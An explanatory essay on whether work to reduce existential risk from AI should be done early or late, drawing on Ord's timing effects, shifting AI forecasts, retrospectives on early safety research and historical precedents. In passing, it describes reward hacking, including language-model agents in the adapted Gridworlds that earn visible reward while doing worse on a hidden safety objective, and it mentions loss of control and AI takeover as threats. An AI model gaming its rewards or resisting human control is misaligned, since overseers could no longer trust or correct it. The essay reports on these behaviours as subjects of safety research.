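# Early versus late timing of work on existential risk from AI

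## The question of timing and the ideas it rests on

The value of work to reduce existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) can depend heavily on when people do it. For example, a researcher may want to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims that people intend for them. She can start on an alignment problem this year, but it may turn out to be a problem that nobody has. She can instead spend the year recruiting and training other people to work on it, but then she produces no research this year, and the effort helps only if her recruits have time to use their training. Or she can wait until the systems that matter exist and someone understands how they work, but by then it may be too late.

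Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. AI could cause either. Developers might build systems far more capable than people, fail to align them, and permanently lose control of them. People might also use AI to make weapons, such as engineered pathogens, that they could not have made without it. Some people who build AI share these worries. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, lists loss of control and misuse for bioterrorism among the serious risks of AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI capabilities may accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems.

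### Marginal value and two levels of work

Comparing the researcher's options requires the idea of marginal value, which is the difference one more unit of work makes, given the work other people do anyway. If L hours of work on a problem reduce risk by a total of B(L), the marginal value of an hour is the slope of B at L. This can be very different from the average, B(L)/L. Most problems show diminishing returns, meaning that the slope falls as L grows, because the first few people take the most promising ideas and leave less promising ones for those who come later.

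An extra hour of work on an enormously important problem can accomplish little if many people are already working on it. Timing matters because the number of people working on the problem changes from year to year, and so does what they know. An hour of work can accomplish far more alongside ten colleagues than alongside ten thousand, but it can also accomplish far less if the ten are guessing about an AI system that the ten thousand can study directly.

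Work on AI risk can also be divided into object-level and meta-level work. Object-level work, such as alignment research or drafting a safety rule for AI developers, deals directly with the danger. Meta-level work, such as recruiting, training and choosing priorities, increases the amount or quality of later work. One activity can do both. A paper on how AI models deceive their users might contribute to a remedy and also persuade graduate students to enter the field.

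Discussions of timing often conflate two questions. The first is when to do a given kind of work, for example whether recruiting does more good ten years before transformative AI arrives or one year before. The second is whether to prepare for transformative AI arriving soon or late. Transformative AI is AI that could change the world drastically, for instance by doubling the rate of technological progress or by taking over if misaligned.

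Someone who knew that transformative AI would arrive in 2040 would not need to ask the second question, which arrival date to prepare for, but would still have to decide what to do in 2027 and what to leave until 2038. Conversely, two projects that both start tomorrow can prepare for different arrival dates. A team that writes an emergency plan for an AI company to follow if it loses control of a model next year is preparing for early arrival, while a team that founds a university department is preparing for late arrival, since the department will have trained nobody by next year. The mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt has built models of how to divide effort between early and late arrival, but the older discussion mostly concerns the first question, when to do the work.

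### Ord's five effects

The standard list of considerations comes from a short July 2014 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*. It names five effects, all of which favour starting early except nearsightedness, which favours waiting.

- Nearsightedness: the further off a danger is, the less anyone knows about it and about what would help, so people can aim the same hour of work better if they spend it later.
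- Course setting: if effort is heading in the wrong direction, less of it goes to waste the sooner someone finds this out and turns it round.
- Self-improvement: a lasting gain in the capacity of a person or organisation, such as a degree or better management, pays out in every year that follows, so it pays most when it comes first.
- Growth: effort that brings more people or money to the same cause can compound as an investment does, and compounding takes time.
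- Serial depth: some projects consist of steps that people must finish one after another, like the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra labour in the final year cannot fully make up for a late start.

From this list Ord drew a rough schedule. Over the following decade, people trying to reduce existential risk should do more meta-level work, such as course setting, self-improvement and growth. In the decades after that, they should turn more to object-level research on specific risks.

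Ord's argument rests on comparative advantage. A community that will do both kinds of work over several decades achieves more in total by doing each kind in the period that suits it. He does not claim that early research is worthless, though he thought it plausible that such research has less than a tenth of the expected value it would have later. General-purpose resources such as money, political influence and trained supporters suit the early period because they remain useful when plans change, whichever danger turns out to matter most. A safety technique for one design of AI system loses most of its value if nobody builds that design.

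Ord allowed for exceptions. Some early research may be necessary to learn whether a danger is credible, or which part of it deserves attention. Some may give the subject the academic standing to attract mainstream researchers. And a movement that stays abstract for a long time will struggle to raise funds or hold together. He argued that in all these cases the early research is valuable for its effects on course setting, self-improvement and growth, so his overall view still holds.

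That reply is fair, but it makes the picture rather hard to refute. If an early research project succeeds and a field grows around it, the success counts in favour of the schedule. Evidence against the schedule would have to be early research that mattered for its direct results and that people could not have done as well later.

Ord estimated that something like 25 to 35 years remained before most of the risk from AI would arise. He based this on a survey of 174 experts by the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. The experts' median estimate for when there would be a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. The median for a subgroup of leading AI researchers was 2050.

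The schedule depends on that figure, though the five effects do not. A community with thirty years left can spend ten of them on recruitment and still have twenty in which to use the recruits, but a community with three years left does not have time for this.

### A deadline that nobody knows

The decade that Ord set aside for meta-level work ended in 2024. But "early" and "late" in the argument refer to the time left until transformative AI arrives, not to calendar dates, so the end of that decade doesn't by itself mean that his advice now favours object-level research. Nobody knows how much time is left. An alignment project that begins in December 2026 is late if transformative AI arrives in 2028 and early if it arrives in 2045, and the people running it cannot tell which while they are doing the work.

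In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes several dates that people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the date when an AI system first has a given capability, the date when AI changes the physical world, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer alter the outcome. For planning work on existential risk, the point of no return is the date that matters, but most forecasts concern capabilities. Ord uses transformative AI as a stand-in, and describes it as the deadline for alignment in an interview with Robert Wiblin (2026).

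A view about an unknown date is best stated as a probability distribution, and "AI timelines" usually means a person's distribution over when transformative AI will arrive. Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. That leaves about a 10% chance that it arrives before about 2029 and a 10% chance that it arrives after about 2126.

His median is close to 2040, the date from the survey he used in 2014, although the two milestones differ. The survey's date was 26 years away when he cited it, but his own median is now 12 years away.

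Ord justifies the wide interval by arguing that well-informed people disagree about the date, and that nobody is entitled to much confidence that everyone on the other side is mistaken. He adds that many of these people have broad distributions themselves. His example is Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years. Kokotajlo has a reputation for expecting AI very soon, but the distribution Ord reproduces, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, had its peak in 2028, its median in 2030 and a tenth of its probability after 2050.

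Ord then divided this distribution by American presidential term. It implied a 28% chance of arrival during the current term, which ends in January 2029, a 35% chance during the next term, 13% during the one after, and 24% later still. On these numbers, a training programme whose graduates begin useful work in January 2033 has a 63% chance of producing them too late and a 37% chance of producing them in time, possibly with decades to spare. A planner who looked only at the median of 2030 would cancel the programme without noticing the 37% chance.

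Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario, have since moved to earlier dates. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather replace all its human researchers with it than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

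The largest single reason for the change was a report by METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based distributions had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is strong evidence that progress is faster than they had thought, and also a reason to be careful with the model. They say they have not settled why it went wrong.

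Others have changed their forecasts less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in that year as the baseline. Ord's median was still 2038 when Wiblin interviewed him in July, before the METR report.

The forecasts have also moved in both directions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2030 in late 2020 and 2027 at the end of 2022. By January 2026 it had moved later, to December 2030. Three months after that, in the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), it had moved about a year and a half earlier, so anyone planning a career around his median would have had to revise the plan several times.

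Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has assumed in its forecasts that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with nobody deliberately slowing it down. Even on that assumption, one of its forecasters, Brendan Halstead, estimated at that time a 20% chance that AI able to replace a company's human programmers would not exist by January 2035.

Without the assumption, the date depends partly on what companies and governments decide. Amodei wants the industry to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. How much time this would add depends on how it is done. He later proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for their own AI research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to simulate a 60-day wait and found that it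 delayed superintelligence by about four months. That delay is small compared with Ord's 12 years, but it matters much more if the deadline is next year.

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

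Some forecasts were off by a wide margin. In 2025 Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. AI reached 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-produced solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

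We can't infer a date for transformative AI directly from this record. Eighteen months is a short period, and the forecasts were furthest off on mathematics and programming, where progress has been especially quick. Todd also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and these effects are closer to what "transformative" means. Still, anyone who relied on the typical expert forecast of early 2025 would have thought they had more time than they did. That is a reason to give early dates more weight than they had in such forecasts, without ruling out late ones. Mowshowitz, who takes the possibility of superintelligence in 2027 very seriously, rejects any plan that needs more time than that or has no fallback if superintelligence doesn't arrive by the end of that year.

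## The cost of working before the danger is well understood

Ord explains nearsightedness with an imaginary researcher who considers AI the largest existential risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safer. By the end of the decade, she might learn that another risk was more urgent, that self-improvement was the wrong part of AI risk to study, or that she should have worked on regulating AI research instead of on the technology. Mainstream AI researchers might have solved her problem for their own reasons, and later researchers might have tools that let them do the same work in a fraction of the time. Ord faults her for exposing her work to bad luck when she could have waited, though he doesn't blame her for failing to foresee these outcomes.

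Most of these losses come from ignorance, so a good enough forecast would prevent them, but it wouldn't make up for having worse tools. A researcher in 2014 who knew exactly how people would build the first transformative AI would still have worked more slowly than someone with the software of 2026. Duplicated work can keep some of its value. If a researcher finds a result in 2018 that mainstream researchers would have found in 2024, other people get six extra years to build on it.

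Ord suggests that early research might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. Moderate losses could produce that figure. If each of the five ways to lose value independently removes 37% of whatever is left, about 10% remains (0.63^5). Nobody has measured these percentages, and the losses are unlikely to be independent. If they tend to fall on the same projects, more than a tenth survives on average, because a project that has lost its value by addressing the wrong risk has none left to lose by using the wrong approach.

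### A yearly rate of loss

We need a yearly rate to calculate how much is lost by working five years too early. Ord doesn't give one, but his estimate of a tenfold loss between "now" and "later" implies one if we assume that the loss builds up evenly. He doesn't assume this, so the result is only an illustration.

Suppose that research done T years before people need it keeps a fraction V(T) = e^(−λT) of its value, where λ is the rate of loss. A tenfold loss over 30 years, the middle of Ord's 2014 range, gives λ = ln(10)/30, or about 7.7% a year (7.4% if compounded annually). At this rate, research done nine years ahead keeps half its value, and research done five years ahead keeps about 68%.

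This reason for waiting weakens as the deadline gets closer. With 12 years left, which is Ord's current median, research done today keeps 40% of its value. With three years left, the short end of his 80% interval, it keeps 79%, and a community that waits to avoid losing the other 21% may run out of time.

The constant rate is doubtful, though, because knowledge about AI tends to arrive in bursts. Much of what a researcher in 2014 could not have known about the systems of 2026 became clear within a few years, when large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text, like the ones behind ChatGPT) overtook other kinds of AI. Research can lose most of its value quickly if it is done just before such a change, but may lose very little for years if it is done just after.

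In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) directly guessed how fast research loses its value, as one input to a model of when funders should spend their money. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In their model, research is a stock that grows with spending and shrinks as findings become irrelevant or people forget them. Their central guess is a loss of 3% a year, which gives a half-life of about 23 years. Their 90% interval runs from 1% to 20%, which gives half-lives from 69 years down to three and a half. Cook supplied the numbers and says he spent at least five minutes thinking about each one, and sometimes no more.

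They also guessed that between 1% and 30% of current research on large language models would still be useful if AGI came only in 2050. They divided by 38 years to get a yearly rate, but 2050 was only 28 years away when they wrote. Over 28 years, the guesses imply a loss of about 4% to 16% a year.

So even their most optimistic guess about language-model research implies a faster loss than their central figure of 3%. Part of the gap is reasonable, since not all safety research in 2022 concerned language models and more general work should last longer. However, keeping 30% over 38 years means losing 3.2% a year, so the error may also affect the central figure.

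The choice of rate matters more the further ahead people work:

| Yearly loss | Where it comes from | Value kept after 5 years | After 12 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Cook and Corlouer's central guess | 86% | 70% | 41% |
| 4.3% | 30% of language-model research still useful after 28 years | 81% | 60% | 28% |
| 7.7% | Ord's tenfold loss, spread over 30 years | 68% | 40% | 10% |
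| 16% | 1% of language-model research still useful after 28 years | 44% | 14% | under 1% |

Ord disagrees with Cook and Corlouer less than the table suggests, because their figures measure different things. Ord's tenth includes the loss from doing work that others would have done anyway and from working without later tools. Cook and Corlouer's 3% covers only findings that become irrelevant or disappear. They suggest using a separate discount rate for the chance that someone else solves the problem. So we should expect their figure to be lower than his even if all three agreed about the facts.

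The guess that as little as 1% would survive may be too pessimistic. *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk...* considers what would happen to today's alignment research if the first dangerous AI were not a large language model. Its author was surprised by how much might transfer directly. Well-aligned language models might also help people train and oversee whatever replaced them. The research most likely to lose its value is research that depends on quirks of the current design, such as work on chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. These arguments concern an AI system that nobody has built, so they can't settle the number, but there is now some history to check it against.

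### What lasted from before 2018

AI safety research from before 2018 offers a partial test of nearsightedness, because few of the researchers expected language models to matter so much. Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, recalls in *What just happened?* (2026) that the few people at DeepMind who thought seriously about AGI believed it would need some kind of body, if only a simulated one. One team spent a while developing a huge virtual world in which agents would learn partly by hunting and eating each other, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

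We can therefore check which early safety work applied to the language models that were developed instead. This is only a partial test because the systems that pose an existential risk may differ from today's language models as much as those models differ from the agents of 2016.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study alignment, did the most abstract of the early work. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would make decisions, reason about itself and cooperate with other agents. According to Ngo, Nate Soares and his colleagues were guided by the question of what people would still be unable to solve even if the challenge were far simpler. This approach looks like a good defence against nearsightedness, because a theorem about ideal agents in general doesn't go out of date when engineers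 change the design of a particular one.

The theorems haven't gone out of date, but people have found little use for them in language models. One early contributor, whose main result is cited in a paper on cooperation between agents, sees little connection between agent foundations and aligning the AIs that companies are building now, and values the subject as an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy. They said so in the comments on another essay in Ngo's series, also called *What just happened?*.

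MIRI (2024) wrote in a strategy update that the whole alignment field, itself included, had made little progress compared with what the problem requires. In 2017 it had started an engineering-heavy research programme, different from agent foundations, and by December 2020 Soares judged that this programme had "largely failed". By the end of 2024, MIRI had made informing policymakers and the public its main focus because it judged that progress had been far too slow to prevent disaster.

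MIRI's complaint is that alignment research is running out of time. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that AGI was nine years away. If the problem was a lack of time, starting later would have made it worse.

Wei Dai, a longstanding participant in these debates, offers a different diagnosis that fits Ord's argument better. He argues in the comments on Ngo's essay that MIRI was planning for a small team to build a safe, self-improving AI itself. If he is right, some of MIRI's research prepared for a project that never took place, while the people who built advanced AI used other methods. Others in the discussion question whether MIRI still had this plan by 2016.

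Agent foundations does have defenders. Ngo is enthusiastic about it as a way to understand and align neural networks, a use that neither MIRI nor its critics had much in mind at the time. A MIRI employee, speaking personally in a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, called the work an obviously good bet for its time and credited it with ideas that are now basic to discussions of agency. The lack of a breakthrough is also weak evidence that none is possible, because very few people have tried. One reader of the 2024 update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original approach to the alignment problem. But anyone who funded the agenda in 2013 in the hope of directly helping to align the systems of 2026 has so far got very little for the money.

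*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), whose lead author was Dario Amodei, stayed much closer to the machine learning of its day. It uses a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases (negative side effects). It might find a way to collect its reward without cleaning anything (reward hacking). Its owners can't check every corner, so it has to learn what they want from occasional inspections (scalable oversight). It might try something disastrous while it is learning (safe exploration). And it might fail in a building unlike the one it learned in (distributional shift).

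Reward hacking has lasted best as a research topic. By 2026 there was enough research on it for a survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), which also cites a 2022 attempt to measure progress on scalable oversight for language models.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) offers a more direct test. It adapts the AI Safety Gridworlds, which Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, for use with language models. The Gridworlds are very simple environments for testing the safety of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Without training on the tasks, the most capable language models systematically earned a high visible reward while doing worse on a hidden safety objective. Some behaviour that looked safe reflected a misunderstanding of the task. The nine-year-old tests, once adapted, still detected a real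 fault in systems their designers had never seen.

The side-effects problem has aged less well, at least in its original form. Designers had to put everything they cared about into a reward function, the formula that determines the agent's reward. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) still described the problem this way five years later, saying that a complex environment contains too many kinds of "vases" for anyone to program in a penalty for each. Ngo recalls in another 2026 essay, *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, that the machine learning of the time had no natural place even for plain-language instructions to an AI. A language model told to tidy a room has been trained on a great deal of text about vases and how people feel when someone breaks one. It may still break one, but designers no longer have to specify a penalty for each kind of object.

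The meaning of safe exploration has changed. The 2016 paper warned that some of its problems only make sense for reinforcement learning, and a system that only learns to predict text doesn't explore in the relevant sense. Exploration has since become a problem for language-model agents, but nearly the opposite one. The cleaning robot might try too many things, whereas *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* traces the failures it reports to models that try too few. These models start out competent, settle on a strategy that earns reward, and never discover the safe one.

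The list was also incomplete. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2023) compares the field's vocabulary with real incidents involving AI systems. The vocabulary covers a range of them, but a fuller account of why systems and their safeguards fail needs to include the people and organisations around them. The 2016 paper seems to have kept much of its value, but it mostly poses questions, so Ord could fairly describe it as course setting.

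Learning from human preferences is the strongest evidence against the view that early technical work rarely survives. Researchers including Paul Christiano, Leike and Amodei developed the method around 2017. People choose which of two samples of a system's behaviour they prefer. A second model learns to predict these choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the system to score well according to that model. The researchers first used the method to teach agents simple behaviours in toy environments.

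Within about five years, OpenAI had used the same method to train InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. OpenAI's raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3, a model with more than 100 times as many parameters. OpenAI also used the method for ChatGPT, and DeepMind and Anthropic adopted it. Almost all of the engineering carried over to language models.

It is unclear whether this work reduced existential risk. Ngo argues that a far-sighted person who cared only about making AI more capable would have done much the same work. If so, commercial developers would probably have developed the method anyway, and the safety researchers mostly saved them some time. There is some evidence that it would have taken them a while. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, thought the method was too simple to work, and later said a real chatbot needed it.

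Ngo also thinks the work did harm. ChatGPT drew many billions of dollars into AI, and he calls its launch one of the most accelerating events in the history of the field. Christiano thinks ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect without the method, if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. Ngo finds this hard to believe, and points to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which by his account was not trained with the method and gave fairly unhinged answers.

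The dispute affects how we count the losses from working early. The losses Ord describes can reduce the value of research to zero but not below it. If Ngo is right, early safety research can have negative value, and the table of yearly losses omits the most serious loss.

Christiano, Leike and Geoffrey Irving justified the method as a first step towards scalable oversight, but that purpose was largely lost. Each of them had a more ambitious proposal for the oversight itself. Irving's was to have AI systems debate each other so that a person could judge the result. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the next step never happened, and that Anthropic instead handed more and more of the checking to AI systems themselves.

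Christiano had also argued against the nearsightedness objection, the claim that nobody could do meaningful work without knowing more about what powerful AI would look like. He replied that researchers could study "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo is critical of the research strategy that came out of this, but thinks the forecast has proved correct.

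That is a success for working early, but it was a bet on the methods of the day, and similar bets failed. In 2019, for example, Ngo, Leike and Miljan Martic, then on DeepMind's safety team, worked on virtual characters that followed instructions in game-like environments, which was also a reasonable guess about where AI was heading.

Ngo believes that the field's informal concepts have lasted better than many of its papers. His examples include corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances). These concepts did not fit into mainstream machine learning, but he argues that some of them turned out to describe language models better than mainstream concepts did. He is less impressed by attempts to restate the ideas in terms that machine learning researchers would accept, including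 a MIRI paper that formalised why agents with very different goals might seek the same resources, and a paper of his own. Some of the concepts date from after 2018, so not all of the evidence concerns early work. His account still suggests that a good description of a problem can stay useful for longer than a technique for solving it.

We can't judge from these cases whether Ord's "less than a tenth" was right, because nobody knows what the same researchers would have achieved by doing the same work later. The examples are also among the best-known work of their time. A typical safety paper from 2015 has probably lost far more of its value than *Concrete Problems* has, but nobody writes retrospectives about it. The people who do write retrospectives took part in the events, often with strong views about who went wrong.

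### Early action on other dangers

Other technologies have longer histories. In AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), the researcher Rick Korzekwa looked for cases in which people acted a decade or more ahead of a problem under conditions like those that AI safety seems to face. Korzekwa scored 20 candidates from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average:

| Criterion | What a high score means | Weight |
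|---|---|---|
| Years in advance | People acted long before the threat arrived | 20 |
| Feedback | They had little chance to learn from mistakes along the way | 10 |
| Complex prediction | The solution depended on a complicated forecast | 5 |
| Novelty | Solutions to past threats didn't fit | 3 |
| Severity | The threat was grave and global | 2 |
| Scientific concern | Most scientists did not share the worry | 2 |
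| Specificity | The solution had few other uses | 2 |

Korzekwa found no clear example of a prescient action, though six cases seemed worth further study. The candidates' average score was 5.6. They fell furthest short on acting early and acting without feedback, which together make up about two thirds of the total weight.

Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin could produce resistant bacteria scored highest of the 20, at 7.11. AI Impacts credits Fleming with warning more than 20 years before the first documented resistance to penicillin. This looks like an error, since doctors were already finding penicillin-resistant staphylococci in hospital patients in the 1940s. Four of the other cases were the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, preparation for geomagnetic storms that could wreck power grids, efforts to save the Cavendish banana from a spreading fungus, and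 Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop encryption that quantum computers can't break. The sixth appears to be a 2006 conference on such encryption, which Korzekwa could not find enough information to score.

Many of the other cases did not qualify as examples of early work on a poorly understood danger. Clair Patterson's campaign against leaded petrol and the Moscow–Washington hotline were responses to problems people could already see. The year 2000 computer bug was easy to fix without starting very early. Preparations for Hurricane Katrina drew on experience with earlier hurricanes.

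Korzekwa spent about half an hour on each of the 20 cases, and his high estimates were on average 80% above his low ones. He found the cases by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty, all of which favour famous episodes over efforts that failed and left no trace. Even if the 20 were a random sample, finding no clear examples would be compatible with a true frequency of up to about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Most importantly, the scores measure how closely a case resembles AI safety, not whether the action worked, so the shortage of precedents in the survey does not amount to a record of failure.

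The finding about feedback is more useful. Even the cases where Korzekwa had expected very little feedback provided enough to help the people making preparations. He says this could mean that feedback is common, in which case AI safety should get some too, or that AI is an unusual danger that people must handle correctly on the first try. Each may be true of different parts of the problem. Researchers can now see a capable language model fail a safety test, which nobody could do in 2014, but they still can't safely practise on a system that is able to take over.

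For comparison, Korzekwa also scored the physicist Leó Szilárd, who got 7.24, higher than all 20 candidates. Szilárd is especially useful for thinking about timing because he acted on the danger of nuclear weapons in 1934 and again in 1939, before and after other scientists discovered nuclear fission in late 1938.

In 1934 Szilárd filed a patent on the nuclear chain reaction. The British War Office declined to keep it secret, but the Admiralty agreed to in 1936, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks*. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian tells Katja Grace that he thinks Szilárd's real aim was to interest the British authorities in funding the research. They weren't interested, and Wellerstein doesn't blame them. Szilárd assumed in the patent that some nuclear reaction absorbs one neutron and releases more than one, but he didn't know which. He imagined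 something like artificial radioactivity and wanted to start his experiments with iridium, 15 places away from uranium in the periodic table, so in Ord's terms he had the right risk but the wrong approach.

By 1939 Szilárd knew about fission, and he persuaded American, British and Danish scientists not to publish on chain reactions. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused and published. According to the summary of Grace's case study in MIRI's *New report* (2015), that publication caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. Szilárd's efforts probably still slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have mattered much, since Germany was far behind the United States for other reasons. His efforts also created a system for reviewing sensitive papers. The government later took over this system, and it grew into the secrecy regime of the Manhattan Project.

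Szilárd thus achieved more against the same danger in 1939, six years before the bomb, than he had in 1934. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as history is likely to offer, and it supports Ord. But the comparison is imperfect because the earlier work helped the later work. Wellerstein says that five years of thinking about chain reactions had prepared Szilárd better than anyone to see what fission might mean, so the work he began in 1934 deserves some of the credit for what he achieved in 1939. This fits Ord's view that early work on a specific problem is valuable mainly for its effect on later capacity.

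Popular accounts give Szilárd more credit than this. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* says the letter he persuaded Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt in 1939 eventually led to the Manhattan Project. Wellerstein disagrees, arguing that the letter produced a small committee that paid for feasibility experiments, and that the decisive push came in 1941 from British scientists who had concluded that the United States could build a bomb without great difficulty. The popular version is therefore doubtful evidence that early warnings work.

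Szilárd's early work might also have helped Germany to build a bomb first if the British had funded him in 1934 and he had moved on from iridium to uranium. He knew this, and was later glad that he had not begun his search for the chain reaction while he was in Britain.

Jonah Sinick, who studied historical attempts at long-range planning for MIRI, doubts that Szilárd's patent shows much foresight. Anything that releases an enormous amount of concentrated energy has obvious destructive uses, and Szilárd had fled the Nazis, so he hardly needed a sophisticated forecast to want to keep it from them. On this view, even the best precedent was an easier problem than the one alignment researchers faced in 2014.

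Sinick's research also covered the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, who worked out more than a century ago how the Earth's temperature depends on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Climate scientists still use his equation. But Arrhenius badly underestimated how quickly people would burn fossil fuels, and he expected warming to benefit humanity.

Fortunately, few people acted on these predictions. Someone who trusted Arrhenius and wanted to help future generations would have had a reason to burn coal faster. This would have done harm even though his physics was right, because the advice also depended on how people would behave and on what warming would do to them. Ord's imaginary researcher loses ten years of work at worst, whereas a follower of Arrhenius could have lost that time and also made the world warmer.

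## Early work that increases the amount and quality of later work

Meta-level work, such as recruiting or training, has two attractions. An hour of it today may produce many hours of useful work later, and it can remain useful even if the forecast that motivated it turns out wrong. A follower of Arrhenius who trained physicists instead of burning coal would have lost very little when the forecast turned out wrong, because physicists can change their minds about the climate.

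### What goes in and what comes back

Self-improvement is the simpler case. Suppose a researcher takes a two-year degree that makes her 50% more productive for the rest of her career. She gives up two years of output and then gains an extra half-year of output for every year she works, so she needs four years after graduating to make up the loss. If the deadline arrives sooner, she would have produced more without the degree. Organisations can also improve themselves, and Ord thinks it particularly important that they reduce their risk of collapsing or of cutting off their own potential to grow.

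Growth works differently because people can reinvest what they get back. In Ord's simplest example, an hour's earnings invested in the stock market might buy two hours of labour after two or three decades. Movement building, or persuading others to give some of their time or money to the cause, can bring faster growth because some recruits recruit others. Ord thought a movement could grow by 10% a year or more until it had reached the people who were easiest to reach or already interested. He guessed that an extra hour of movement building early on could well produce a hundred extra hours later.

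At 20% annual growth, one hour of work becomes about a hundred in 25 years. Ord thought in 2014 that 25 to 35 years remained, so his guess was reasonable at the time. His current median is 12 years away, and by then the same growth would turn one hour into about nine. In three years, one hour would become fewer than two.

Within ten years, an hour spent recruiting can lead to a hundred hours of work, even without compounding. Suppose a recruiter spends 200 hours bringing in one person who would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, and who then works 2,000 hours a year. After ten years the recruit has worked 20,000 hours, or 100 for each hour of recruiting. After two years the ratio is only 20 to one. These figures are invented, and the ratios fall by half if half of the people recruited this way would have joined anyway.

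Growth also levels off. Ord imagines an organisation that can raise $10,000 a year after costs and eventually becomes able to raise $1 million a year. While it is growing, each year's gains help produce the next year's. Once it reaches that ceiling, it raises an extra $990,000 every year, but the extra money no longer leads to further growth. Reaching the ceiling ten years before the deadline brings in an extra $9.9 million, and reaching it five years before brings in half that. As with the researcher's degree, the gain is proportional to the time left. Ord therefore suggests treating growth as self-improvement when a long plateau will follow it.

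The plateau also limits the value of a head start. If the organisation was going to reach the same maximum size anyway, starting a year earlier gives it one more year at that size, whereas a simple compounding formula would imply that it stays permanently larger.

### Growth against an unknown deadline

Suppose a community puts all its effort into growth for n years. Its available effort grows by a fraction g each year, AI has a constant chance h of arriving each year, and the effort is worthless if AI arrives first. The expected effort at the end, as a multiple of what the community started with, is

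M = [(1 + g)(1 − h)]^n

If effort grows 20% a year, it is 6.2 times larger after ten years. If AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the community has a 35% chance of getting to use that effort, so the expected effort is about 2.2 times the original. If the yearly chance is 20%, the chance of getting to use it falls to 11% and the expected effort to about 0.7 times the original, so the community would do better to use its original effort at once.

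The break-even point is h = g/(1 + g), which is just under 17% for 20% growth. It doesn't depend on the number of years, so waiting longer increases a bet's gain or loss but never changes whether the bet is worth making.

| Growth per year | Effort after ten years | Expected multiple at 10% yearly chance of AI | Expected multiple at 20% yearly chance | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 times | 0.9 | 0.3 | 9% |
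| 20% | 6.2 times | 2.2 | 0.7 | 17% |
| 25% | 9.3 times | 3.2 | 1.0 | 20% |

Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving in the next five years, or roughly 4.4% a year. On that view, even slow growth is a good bet. The distribution he reproduces from Kokotajlo implies about 11% a year until January 2029 and 15% a year for the next four years, so 20% growth would still do slightly better than break even. But Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since moved their forecasts earlier. If the deadline has an even chance of falling within the next year, a community would have to double in that year to break even.

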